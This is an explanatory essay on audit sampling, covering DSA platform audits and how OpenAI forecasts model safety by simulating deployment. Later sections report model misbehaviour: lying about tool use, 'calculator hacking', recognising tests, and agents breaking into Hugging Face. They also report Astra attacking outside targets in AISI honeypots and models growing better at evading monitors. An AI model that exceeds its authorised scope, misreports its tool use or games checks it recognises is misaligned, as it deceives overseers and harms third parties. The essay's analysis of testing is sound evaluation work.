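Sekwenz and colleagues also examined 19 first-round reports to see how platforms and auditors had used sampling. Platforms must assess their own risks each year, and these self-assessments differed widely. The researchers listed 15 platforms or groups of platforms in a table and marked the sampling method as unclear for ten.

Snapchat and TikTok each used a different half of the approach financial auditors use. Snapchat drew random samples every day to estimate how much content broke its rules, and stated a confidence level and margin of error. The researchers considered it the best example, but noted gaps in its handling of emerging risks. TikTok's election sampling concentrated on popular videos and high-priority events, and the researchers noted that it lacked a general evaluation of risk.

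Among the outside auditors, EY disclosed the most about sample sizes. Its audit of Facebook describes "a sample of 25 when the population is greater than 250 occurrences". For smaller populations, EY tested 10%, with a minimum of five items. If a sample of 25 contained an exception, EY tested at least 15 more items.

These samples check whether an item has a required attribute, such as whether a decision is correct or a record is present. EY explained that other methods didn't apply because the populations had no quantities comparable to balances of money. But some online populations do have a natural measure of size. An auditor could sample views instead of videos, just as monetary unit sampling selects pounds instead of invoices, so a video seen by millions would be much more likely to be selected than one seen by ten people.

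If a random sample of 25 items contains no failures, an auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 11%. In its audit of Snapchat, EY gives 5% as the limit for actual or projected error. If the true error rate were exactly 5%, a sample of 25 would still contain no failures 28% of the time. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes a sample of about 60 items with no failures, as in the PCAOB's example.

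Testing 15 more items after finding one exception in 25 is reasonable, but one exception in 40 still gives an upper limit of about 11% on the exception rate, almost the same as none in 25. Confidence in that limit also falls to about 92%, because the auditor has two chances to accept the result.

Samples of 25 are easier to defend when the auditor has other evidence. If the same unchanged program handles every notice and the auditor has inspected it, a few examples may be enough to confirm that it works. Samples this small are a poor way to look for rare failures in a system whose output depends on the user. A failure that affects one use in 1,000 would appear in a sample of 25 only about 2.5% of the time.

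Other firms disclosed less. KPMG mostly used random samples, with larger ones for higher-risk controls. Deloitte used both statistical and non-statistical samples, but according to Sekwenz and colleagues, its reports did not identify the mathematical models used to set sample sizes or explain when its auditors had relied on judgement instead. The appendix on test procedures and sampling takes up one of the 86 pages in BDO's *Independent Service Auditor's Report* (2025) on X.

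### How auditors tested the algorithms

In a second study, *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) examined how the auditors had tested algorithms. They compared four first-round reports, three by EY on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram and one by KPMG on TikTok. They coded how each auditor had assessed users' control over recommender systems, the ban on profiling minors for advertising, and the ban on targeting advertisements with sensitive personal data such as health or political opinions.

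EY reported that it had "inspected the changes to the recommender system outputs before and after modifying the options" on YouTube. It concluded that users' choices influenced the system, but gave no measure of how much. On Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that the options existed and were easy to reach, which does not show whether choosing one changes what a user sees.

KPMG tried to establish whether TikTok's options had worked throughout the audited period, but reported that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" TikTok had made to its recommender systems. A recommender system may change many times during a year, so a test in May provides little evidence about January unless the auditor knows what changed in between.

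The tests concerning minors differed even more. EY stated that it had validated YouTube's separation of minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but it published neither an accuracy figure nor a method. In the Meta audit, EY's definition of "reasonable certainty" about a user's age relied on the age the user had stated. Meta had stopped showing advertisements to users it identified as minors, so EY could examine a simpler rule. But neither Meta's protection nor EY's definition would cover a child registered as an adult.

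For sensitive data, EY checked that YouTube's advertisers could choose only from a list of permitted targeting options. At Meta, it noted that the advertiser's contract made the data controller responsible for the data used in a campaign. KPMG tested whether TikTok's moderation system blocked advertisements with forbidden keywords. None of these checks would rule out indirect targeting, in which an advertiser reaches people with a particular illness through apparently harmless interests they share.

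KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it had acknowledged the limits of its evidence, while platforms whose reports gave few details of comparable tests received positive ones. Solarova and colleagues suggest that the conclusions may partly reflect the auditors' methods. They cannot separate the effect of the auditor from differences between the platforms, because they had only four reports and a different firm audited TikTok. They also had only the public versions, and the confidential annexes may describe the tests in more detail.

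They also propose using simulated users. To test the profiling of minors, an auditor would create two groups of accounts that differ only in age (14–17 and 18–25). Each account would watch videos on assigned topics for up to an hour a day over, for example, 20 days. The auditor would then count the advertisements related to those topics.

This would test the system's behaviour more directly than reading its documentation, but the proposed rule for interpreting the results is flawed. The researchers would conclude that the platform was profiling minors if minors did not receive significantly fewer personalised advertisements than adults. A test with too few accounts could fail to find a significant difference even if one existed. A significantly lower number would not prove compliance either, because the platform could be profiling minors less often than adults. The auditor would need to compare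 minors' advertisements with those expected without profiling and decide in advance how large a difference matters.

Simulated users are also better for targeted testing than for estimating how common a failure is. They can show that a failure occurs under particular conditions, but the researchers acknowledge that current scenarios cover a small part of real use and that the simulated behaviour is often unrealistic. Applying the failure rate from these tests to the whole platform would require evidence of how often real users behave the same way.

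### From many conclusions to one opinion

Under Article 8 of the European Commission's regulation, the auditor gives a separate conclusion on each obligation. The conclusion is "positive" if the platform complied, "positive with comments" if it complied but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or recommends minor improvements, and "negative" if it did not comply. The auditor must reach each conclusion with *reasonable assurance*, which the regulation defines as high but not absolute.

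The auditor then gives an overall opinion on the DSA's obligations. A single negative conclusion makes this opinion negative. If no conclusion is negative but at least one has comments, the opinion is "positive with comments". An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion or an opinion with reasonable assurance must explain why in the report.

In the receivables ledger, all errors counted against one tolerance, so a small error could remain if the other invoices were accurate enough. A DSA auditor may combine errors within an obligation to see whether they exceed the materiality threshold, but cannot offset a failure to protect minors against good advertising records. This is sensible because the two obligations have no common unit, and compliance with one does not compensate the people harmed by a breach of the other.

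The disadvantage is that readers can learn little from the overall opinion about how well a platform performed. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the second round of audits, some of which KPMG conducted. Across 23 services, 79% of the conclusions on individual obligations were positive and only 6% were negative, yet 19 services (83%) received a negative overall opinion. Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and only the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive one. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

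This is mostly due to the number of obligations audited. If each obligation had an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, 29 obligations would be enough to give 83% of services at least one. KPMG's charts cover more than 60. Auditors' mistakes accumulate in the same way. If an auditor had a 1% chance of wrongly failing each obligation a platform had met, a platform that complied with all 60 would still have a 45% chance of a negative opinion.

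A reader therefore has to look at the individual conclusions to distinguish a late notification from a serious danger to children. In the second round, platforms most often failed in their duty to promptly tell people who reported content what the platform had decided and how to challenge the decision. On this duty, 43% of the conclusions were negative.

### Obligations that auditors leave open

Auditors have often declined to reach conclusions on matters the Commission is already investigating. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors reached no conclusion on whether AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had met their duties to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO had advised auditors against reaching conclusions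 in many such cases, because the Commission may hold relevant evidence they have not seen. Albert suggests that auditors also decline for fear of liability.

The group has a point, since an auditor who lacks important evidence should not claim reasonable assurance. But an open investigation is an obvious reason for doubt, and Article 10 requires more testing when an auditor has reasonable doubts. In a ledger audit, suspicious invoices become key items. If DSA auditors reach no conclusion on the obligations under investigation, readers learn least about the areas where they have most reason to expect problems.

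By contrast, the consulting firm FTI reached negative conclusions on the risk duties in its first audit of X, despite the Commission's investigation. Among other problems, X had claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but could not produce it. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties and hired BDO for the next round. BDO withheld conclusions on the obligations under investigation.

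Auditors also disagreed about how such gaps should affect the overall opinion. According to KPMG, BDO gave X a negative opinion because of the number of investigations, although no individual conclusion was negative. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion in the same circumstance. Under Article 8, a negative opinion requires at least one negative conclusion, so BDO's opinion does not follow from the rule and treats missing evidence as if it were evidence of failure.

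### The second and third rounds

KPMG counted no negative conclusions on recommender systems in the second round, compared with 13–25% for the various obligations a year earlier. On the ban on profiling minors for advertising, negative conclusions rose from none in the first round to 5% in the second, when 85% were positive and 10% were positive with comments. The isolated problems came largely from technical errors that occasionally let advertisements reach users under 18. Small random samples are likely to miss such errors.

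These figures do not show that the tests had become more thorough. KPMG found that reports still disclosed their methods inconsistently. It also found that auditors could not rely on internal controls alone for any service's recommender system and had to examine the results directly, at least in part.

The consolidated text of the auditing regulation lists one correction, from March 2024, and no amendments. The Commission's November 2025 package of proposed changes to EU digital laws leaves out the DSA, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. But the audits now also cover commitments under a code of conduct on hate speech and, from the 2025–26 period, one on disinformation.

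In July 2025, the Commission also published guidelines on protecting minors, which say that asking users to state their age is no longer sufficient by itself. The guidelines are not binding, but they give auditors an outside benchmark to compare with a platform's own standards, including definitions such as Meta's.

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) covers the third-round reports available on 1 December, when some had not yet appeared. Most companies now compared their child protection measures with the guidelines. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would push people towards less safe alternatives and could endanger adults' privacy. FTI, its auditor, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row.

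## OpenAI's simulated deployments compared with its hand-picked hard prompts

Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests it on conversations that earlier models handled badly. It has also recently begun testing models on random samples of ordinary conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared how well the two kinds of test forecast failures in real use. They studied four ChatGPT models from the GPT-5 series, all "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer.

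Auditors can seldom check their estimates against what actually happened. OpenAI could count failures in real conversations after each release, so the study directly compares representative and targeted evidence about the same models.

### How the simulation works

The researchers call their method deployment simulation. It replays old conversations with a new model, in five steps:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, giving every eligible message the same chance. They keep the conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
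2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. A language model acting as a grader checks the replies for each known kind of failure. The share that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader checks replies from real use, and the researchers compare the results with the forecasts.

If a user asked the old model about a tax form and then about a deduction, the new model is given the first question, the old model's answer and the second question. The simulation ends after the new model writes one reply, so it can't show how the user would have reacted. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

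The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or sexual content, and nine concern misbehaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered their forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March, before the release. They then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April. The model was already in use by then, but no one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

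### The hard prompts

OpenAI calls the comparison set Challenging Prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes the set as real conversations built around cases that existing models were not yet handling well. An auditor does something similar when choosing this year's key items from customers whose invoices were wrong last year. The card warns, "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic."

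The researchers turned these results into forecasts in two ways. For the direction of change, they checked whether the new model failed more or fewer of the hard prompts than its predecessor. For the rate itself, they fitted a line in each category:

log(rate in use) = α × log(failure rate on hard prompts) + β.

They estimated α and β from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then entered GPT-5.4's result on the hard prompts into the fitted line. Three points are very few for fitting a line, but no other models in the series were available.

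Only nine of the 20 categories had hard prompts, and all nine concerned harmful content. For all 20, the researchers also tried simply forecasting that the new model would fail at the same rate as the previous one.

### Which forecasts were better

| Comparison | Simulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Correct direction, 13 changes of at least 1.5 times | 12 | Hard prompts: 7 |
| Correct direction, 14 smaller changes | 8 | Hard prompts: 9 |
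| Closer rate for GPT-5.4, nine categories | 6 | Hard prompts: 3 |
| Closer rate for GPT-5.4, all 20 categories | 11 | Previous model's rate: 9 |

The first row is the study's main result, but only four of the 13 changes come from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4. The simulation got all four right, and the hard prompts got two right.

Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties in the extremism category. No model in the comparison had failed any of the extremism prompts, so those prompts could not predict a change in either direction. Without that category, the simulated deployments score nine out of ten and the hard prompts seven out of ten, which is a much smaller gap. The ties still count against the hard prompts, because extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 cases per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and the prompts did not predict it.

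OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the simulation's median error was a factor of 1.5 across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

Simulated deployments forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than the hard prompts did in six of nine categories, but their advantage is less certain than that count suggests. Although the p-value was 0.047, Williams and colleagues caution against treating the result as confirmatory. After seeing the outcomes, they found a calculation mistake in the hard-prompt forecasts. Correcting it reduced the hard prompts' losses from eight categories to six.

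Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming the previous model's rates. It was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Many rates had hardly changed, which favours a forecast of no change. The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. A developer can't use this split when deciding whether to release a model, because nobody knows at that point which rates will change.

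Despite the tie, the simulation is more useful than a forecast of no change, which can never warn of an increase. For example, GPT-5.2 lied about its use of tools in 65 replies per 100,000. The simulation forecast 198 for GPT-5.4, and the researchers later measured 207.

### The forecast for calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", which also involved a tool. In it, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched for information. This behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in ChatGPT across the four releases. They audited a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment only after the model's release, but the audit would have found the behaviour if they had run it beforehand.

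GPT-5.2 did this in 11.0 replies per 100,000. The simulation forecast a rate of 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the measured rate was 35.2. A developer who relied on the forecast would have expected a large drop, but the rate more than tripled.

To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The old and new conversations were then the same, so any large difference had to come from the artificial environment, which explained most of the largest errors. If it had matched real use perfectly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main problem was that they generated replies through different software from the system that serves users. They have since changed this.

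This is non-sampling risk, so replaying more conversations through the same software would not have helped.

### Why the hard prompts forecast rates poorly

The hard prompts would be easy to convert into rates if they exaggerated every kind of failure by the same amount. The results for GPT-5.4 show that they don't:

| Category | Failures on hard prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in use | Ratio of the two rates |
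|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | about 350 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0% | 11.4 | none |

Violence appears more than twice as common as sexual content on the hard prompts, but in actual use it is about one-eighth as common. The platform auditor who over-sampled minors could correct the total by weighting each group by its share of traffic. OpenAI's hard prompts can't be corrected this way because their selection probabilities are unknown.

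The fitted lines substitute for weights, and they work only if the relationship they describe stays stable from one model to the next. In the non-violent wrongdoing category, GPT-5.4 failed none of the hard prompts, so the line forecast 0.7 failures per 100,000. The simulation forecast 12.0, close to the 11.4 measured in use.

The hard prompts also reflect the weaknesses of older models. A new model may handle those conversations well and fail in others that nobody thought to include. Some of the original failures were probably due to chance, since replies vary between runs.

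But a developer who wants to fix a failure needs examples of it, and hard prompts produce them far more often than random messages do. At GPT-5.4's rates, finding 100 harassing replies takes about 480 hard prompts or 158,000 random messages. Hard prompts also directly test whether a new model still fails in cases that OpenAI already considers important.

OpenAI leaves difficult conversations in the traffic it samples, so its simulation already estimates the failure rate for all of that traffic. Adding the failures from the hard prompts would count some problems twice. In a ledger audit, the two results can be added because the auditor takes the key items out before sampling. The hard-prompt failures belong in the audit conclusion as a separate finding about known dangers.

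### Failures too rare for the sample

OpenAI says the simulation in these experiments cannot be expected to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would occur once, on average, in a sample of 200,000 messages, and 37% of such samples would not contain it. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

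The limit is higher for kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues calculate that this rules out only new kinds that occur in at least one reply in 35,000. The calculation assumes that the audit catches every kind that appears ten times or more. Their evidence for this is the retrospective discovery of calculator hacking, which was relatively common.

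Even with more data, the simulation would rarely test abilities that a new model has and its predecessor lacked, because few old conversations include requests for them. A red team can test such abilities immediately. OpenAI therefore describes the simulation as "a complement to, not a replacement for" red teaming and other targeted tests. The researchers suggest over-sampling dangerous conversations and correcting for this afterwards, but they leave that for future work.

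### Conversations outside the sample

The researchers took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, employees' conversations, conversations with file attachments, and the API, through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products. They also left out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, except in a separate experiment.

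Much of the residual had no chance of being selected for the simulation, whereas an auditor sampling a ledger can select any invoice in the residual. Suppose the excluded uses make up 30% of the total and the simulation finds 10 failures per 100,000 replies in the other 70%. If the excluded uses fail at the same rate, the overall rate is also 10 per 100,000. If they fail five times as often, it is 22. The sample can't show which figure is closer to the truth because it contains none of the excluded uses.

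The excluded traffic may differ from the filtered traffic because API customers write their own instructions for the model, people may use Temporary Chats for things they don't want on record, and attachments can be long and unusual. An auditor would have to test these uses separately or leave them out of the conclusion. Williams and colleagues leave them out and say that their estimates are most representative of the filtered traffic.

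That traffic also changes over time. In most categories, the failure rate varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, though changes to OpenAI's instructions and settings may account for part of this. The researchers now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations rather than those from a longer period.

### False alarms by the grader

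A grader that rarely makes mistakes can still greatly overestimate how often a rare failure happens. Suppose 10 in 100,000 replies are harmful, and the grader catches all 10 but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, or about 100. The measured rate is then about 110 per 100,000, 11 times the true rate, and about nine in ten flags are wrong.

The false alarms also hide changes:

| Harmful replies per 100,000 | False alarms | Measured rate |
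|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 105 |
| 10 | 100 | 110 |
| 20 | 100 | 120 |

If the number of harmful replies doubles from 10 to 20, the measured rate rises by only 9%. Checking the forecast after release would not reveal this problem, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the rate it is checked against. If the simulation contained 5 harmful replies per 100,000 and real use contained 20, the forecast would be wrong by a factor of four, but the measured rates would differ by only 14%. A close match between them is therefore weak evidence that the grader is right.

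Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier safety reports. They acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect but do not give a false-alarm rate. The grader flagged 3.7 replies per 100,000 for self-harm, so its false-alarm rate in that category can't have been much above 0.0037%. That is far lower than 0.1%, but it does not show how many of those flags were correct.

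OpenAI has found such mistakes in practice. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the pass rate on hard prompts about hate fell from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 to 86.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, although translating such text does not break its rules. In the simulated deployment, GPT-5.5 also seemed to invent facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations misled the grader, possibly more for one model than the other.

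An auditor could try to subtract the false alarms, but would need to know their rate very precisely. Measuring a 0.1% rate to within 5 per 100,000, at 95% confidence, requires about 1.5 million replies known to be harmless. Having people examine the flagged replies is usually easier, much as a financial auditor follows up when a customer disputes a balance. Reviewing 110 flags would remove the false alarms in the example.

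Reviewing flagged replies cannot find harmful replies that the grader missed. OpenAI tested for such misses in the monitor it uses for coding agents, using 21 real cases that staff had labelled as serious. Over repeated runs, the monitor rated them as serious 97.6% of the time. In a related test, OpenAI removed the description of the relevant misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions to imitate an unforeseen kind of failure. The monitor still flagged nearly all the serious cases as at least moderate, but rated fewer than half as serious.

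### Whether the models recognised the tests

According to OpenAI, models' awareness of being tested has affected the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Simulated deployments should give fewer clues that they are tests, because the prompts come from real users. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 by asking a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model.

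| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy judges the conversation to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in others |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The ordinary tests included coding tasks, mathematics problems and scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception. They often contained obvious clues that they were tests, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

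These ordinary tests did not include the hard prompts, which come from real conversations. OpenAI says that its tests built from real conversations do not have the same problem with evaluation awareness. This problem is therefore unlikely to explain the hard prompts' poor forecasts, and the table does not show that simulation is better than hard prompts at avoiding it.

The two measures of the model's own reasoning were somewhat lower in the simulation than in real use. A reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests this may be because models tend to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly. That may happen less often in a simulation that does not imitate tools.

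Newer models may recognise simulations more often. OpenAI also simulated the use of GPT-6 Astra as a coding agent. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, against 0.76% in the original traffic. Part of the gap may be due to the model, since the original traffic came from several other models. But GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed such signs in 2.8% of the same simulated tasks. In tests by Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, Astra's output mentioned being tested in 41.1–50.6% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did. The simulation was still much harder to recognise than those tests, but it matched real use less closely than it had for GPT-5.2.

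### Simulating agents and their tools

Coding agents are harder to simulate because they read files, run commands and send requests to other systems, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. Those files and systems have changed by the time of the test. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools. They gave this simulator a record of the original task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to some network services. If the new agent runs the same command as the old one, the simulator can return the same result. If the agent takes a different path, the simulator has to run the command on the copied code or make up a plausible response.

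To test how realistic the simulations were, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4-based judge one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. Without the extra information, the judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing. For GPT-6 Astra, it was 42.6%.

A judge may overlook a difference that still changes the agent's behaviour, so comparing rates of misbehaviour is a better check. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, these rates were roughly within the margin of error of those in real use.

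The roughly 120,000 tasks all came from OpenAI employees, and only from cases where the researchers could recover the full state of the code. OpenAI treats the results mainly as evidence about use inside the company. They are weak evidence about customers, who work with different code and give their agents different permissions.

### What an outside auditor can do

OpenAI's researchers could use the company's private conversations, but outside auditors usually cannot. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected these conversations by offering people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their chats anonymously.

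The researchers ran three GPT-5-series models on 100,000 of these conversations. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent conversations. Using WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two models would fail less often 63.9% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could use WildChat to distinguish common failures from rare ones, but not to certify that a failure rate is below a precise tolerance.

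Outside auditors also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. For the misbehaviour categories, the average error was a factor of 2.5 when the grader could read the reasoning and 3.1 when it could not. The difference was not statistically significant, but some failures are hard to judge without the reasoning. For example, a reply may sound confident when the reasoning shows that the model was unsure.

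Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found a more serious weakness in the six categories most closely connected with agents and tools, where errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and are short. About two-thirds of those sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

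Auditors can use public data to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to look for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for targeted tests in artificial conversations. The two methods gave the same order for 53 of the 55 pairs of these models.

Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect common failures, such as inventing facts or obeying too readily. If so, the agreement is weak evidence that ordinary conversations reveal how a model will behave in rare, seriously dangerous situations. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Repeating the test with another judge hardly changed the ranking, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

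OpenAI could calculate the error figures for WildChat only because it had private data to compare the results with. An auditor of another company's model would not know whether the same figures applied, particularly as WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT. In its study, OpenAI also chose which conversations to exclude, drew the sample and supplied the grader. The auditors who will examine ChatGPT under the DSA should be more independent, because the rules forbid a platform from interfering in their choice of sample.

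## How two AI developers reached one safety conclusion before release

A simulated deployment is only one of the tests a developer runs before releasing a model. Anthropic published its full set of results for Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI published its full set for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Each company reduced dozens of results to a short overall statement, although the tests differed in their populations, units and how the testers chose cases.

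These are the developers' own assessments, not independent audits. The developers designed most of the tests and decided what the results meant, though outside organisations ran some of the tests.

### What OpenAI tested before releasing Astra

Most of the evidence on Astra comes from targeted testing. Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on OpenAI's hard prompts from real conversations. OpenAI also tested it with *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Half of the prompts in its fixed set came from an attacker program that had played no part in Astra's training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published with the model, adds that Astra responded more safely than Sol to requests from human red teamers.

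Other targeted tests measured whether Astra respected limits. In one, a second model blocked a command, and the testers checked whether Astra then tried to get around the block. In another, Astra met a warning such as an "access denied" error. In a third, the testers gave it office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, although every task had a safe solution.

The main representative evidence comes from a simulation of Astra working as a coding agent inside OpenAI. The company replayed the final turn of 54,218 past tasks with both Astra and Sol, and a monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

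| Test | How OpenAI chose the cases | Sol failed | Astra failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flag in a hard hacking task | Targeted, after an incident | 55.4% | 0% |
| Blocked command | Targeted | 5% | 0% |
| Warning or access error | Targeted | 64% | 19% |
| Office tasks, without extra instructions on when to ask | Targeted | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Simulated coding tasks, severity 3 or above | Past internal tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

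Astra's rate of ignoring warnings is about 300 times its rate of serious flags in the simulation. The two figures are consistent because ignoring a warning in a low-stakes task is a lesser failure, and the testers made sure every case contained a warning.

The simulation's result is based on 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. If the models were equally prone to misbehave, a split this uneven would occur only a few times in 10,000. Astra's rate is less certain and could plausibly be from 0.04% to 0.09%. Neither model received a severity-4 flag, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the zero-failure bound, the absence of these flags rules out only rates above about one in 18,000 tasks.

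References to being tested appeared more often in Astra's reasoning than in Sol's. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The remaining tasks could still include some in which a model had identified a possible test without mentioning it.

Both companies also found that, in some tests, their new models were better than earlier ones at escaping detection when told to. This matters for the simulation because its monitor relies on the model's written reasoning. If the monitor caught all of Sol's serious actions but only 47% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved equally often. Such a wide gap in detection seems unlikely, since OpenAI reports that highly destructive actions are often recognisable without the reasoning.

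Like OpenAI's earlier simulation of coding agents, this one used only tasks from the company's own staff, so it is mainly evidence about internal use. The alignment tests for the public release, at least, included no equivalent sample of customers' coding tasks.

### The test built after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on difficult problems from a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. In these problems, a model must break into an assigned target and retrieve a piece of data called a flag.

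OpenAI then built a test around the same temptation. It planted a second flag in the infrastructure surrounding some of the hardest ExploitGym problems, which the model had no permission to attack. Stealing that flag took substantial effort but was easier than solving the assigned problem. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. The system card gives 55.4% for Sol at its highest reasoning setting. Neither document reconciles the two figures, but the comparison with Astra is much the same with either.

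In audit terms, this test is a key item chosen for its history of error, because OpenAI's models had already failed in a similar situation.

A test with no failures is stronger evidence when it includes more attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases in this test, which implies at least 400 attempts. If the attempts were independent, finding no failures would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.7% or lower. The bound would be higher if the test repeated the same few problems.

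OpenAI says it didn't build training environments to match this test, although it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The 0% result therefore suggests that Astra applied what it had learned to a new situation, which makes it better evidence than a retest on familiar cases would be. Still, the test contained only two planted services, and Astra's reasoning often included speculation about whether the problem was deliberately impossible.

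A similar test gave a very different result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, simulated difficult hacking challenges in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). In some of these runs, it tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

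Nobody was harmed, because other AI models simulated all the targets. Astra often considered that the targets might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected Astra's actions. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes are simulated, the 12% is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use.

Even so, the honeypot's 0% result does not show that the model stays within scope in general. The rule against projection applies here too. Correcting one invoice in a ledger leaves the others unchanged, whereas training a model to avoid one failure may also reduce related failures, but only tests of those related failures can show whether it has.

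OpenAI made a similar point on 9 September, six days after the release, when it revised the card to clarify that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Readers should weigh the clean results together with the remaining failures, the signs of evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. OpenAI also identified tests it had built after training ended. The card's opening summary now refers readers to these limitations, but the corresponding paragraph in the separate safety overview does not.

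### How OpenAI justified the release

The safety overview makes seven points. Astra is much better at hacking and harder to monitor. It resists jailbreaks better, is better aligned than Sol, behaves more responsibly in browsers and at work, and is safer in high-risk conversations. OpenAI is also monitoring more of its use. The overview does not say how much each point counts or what result would have stopped the release.

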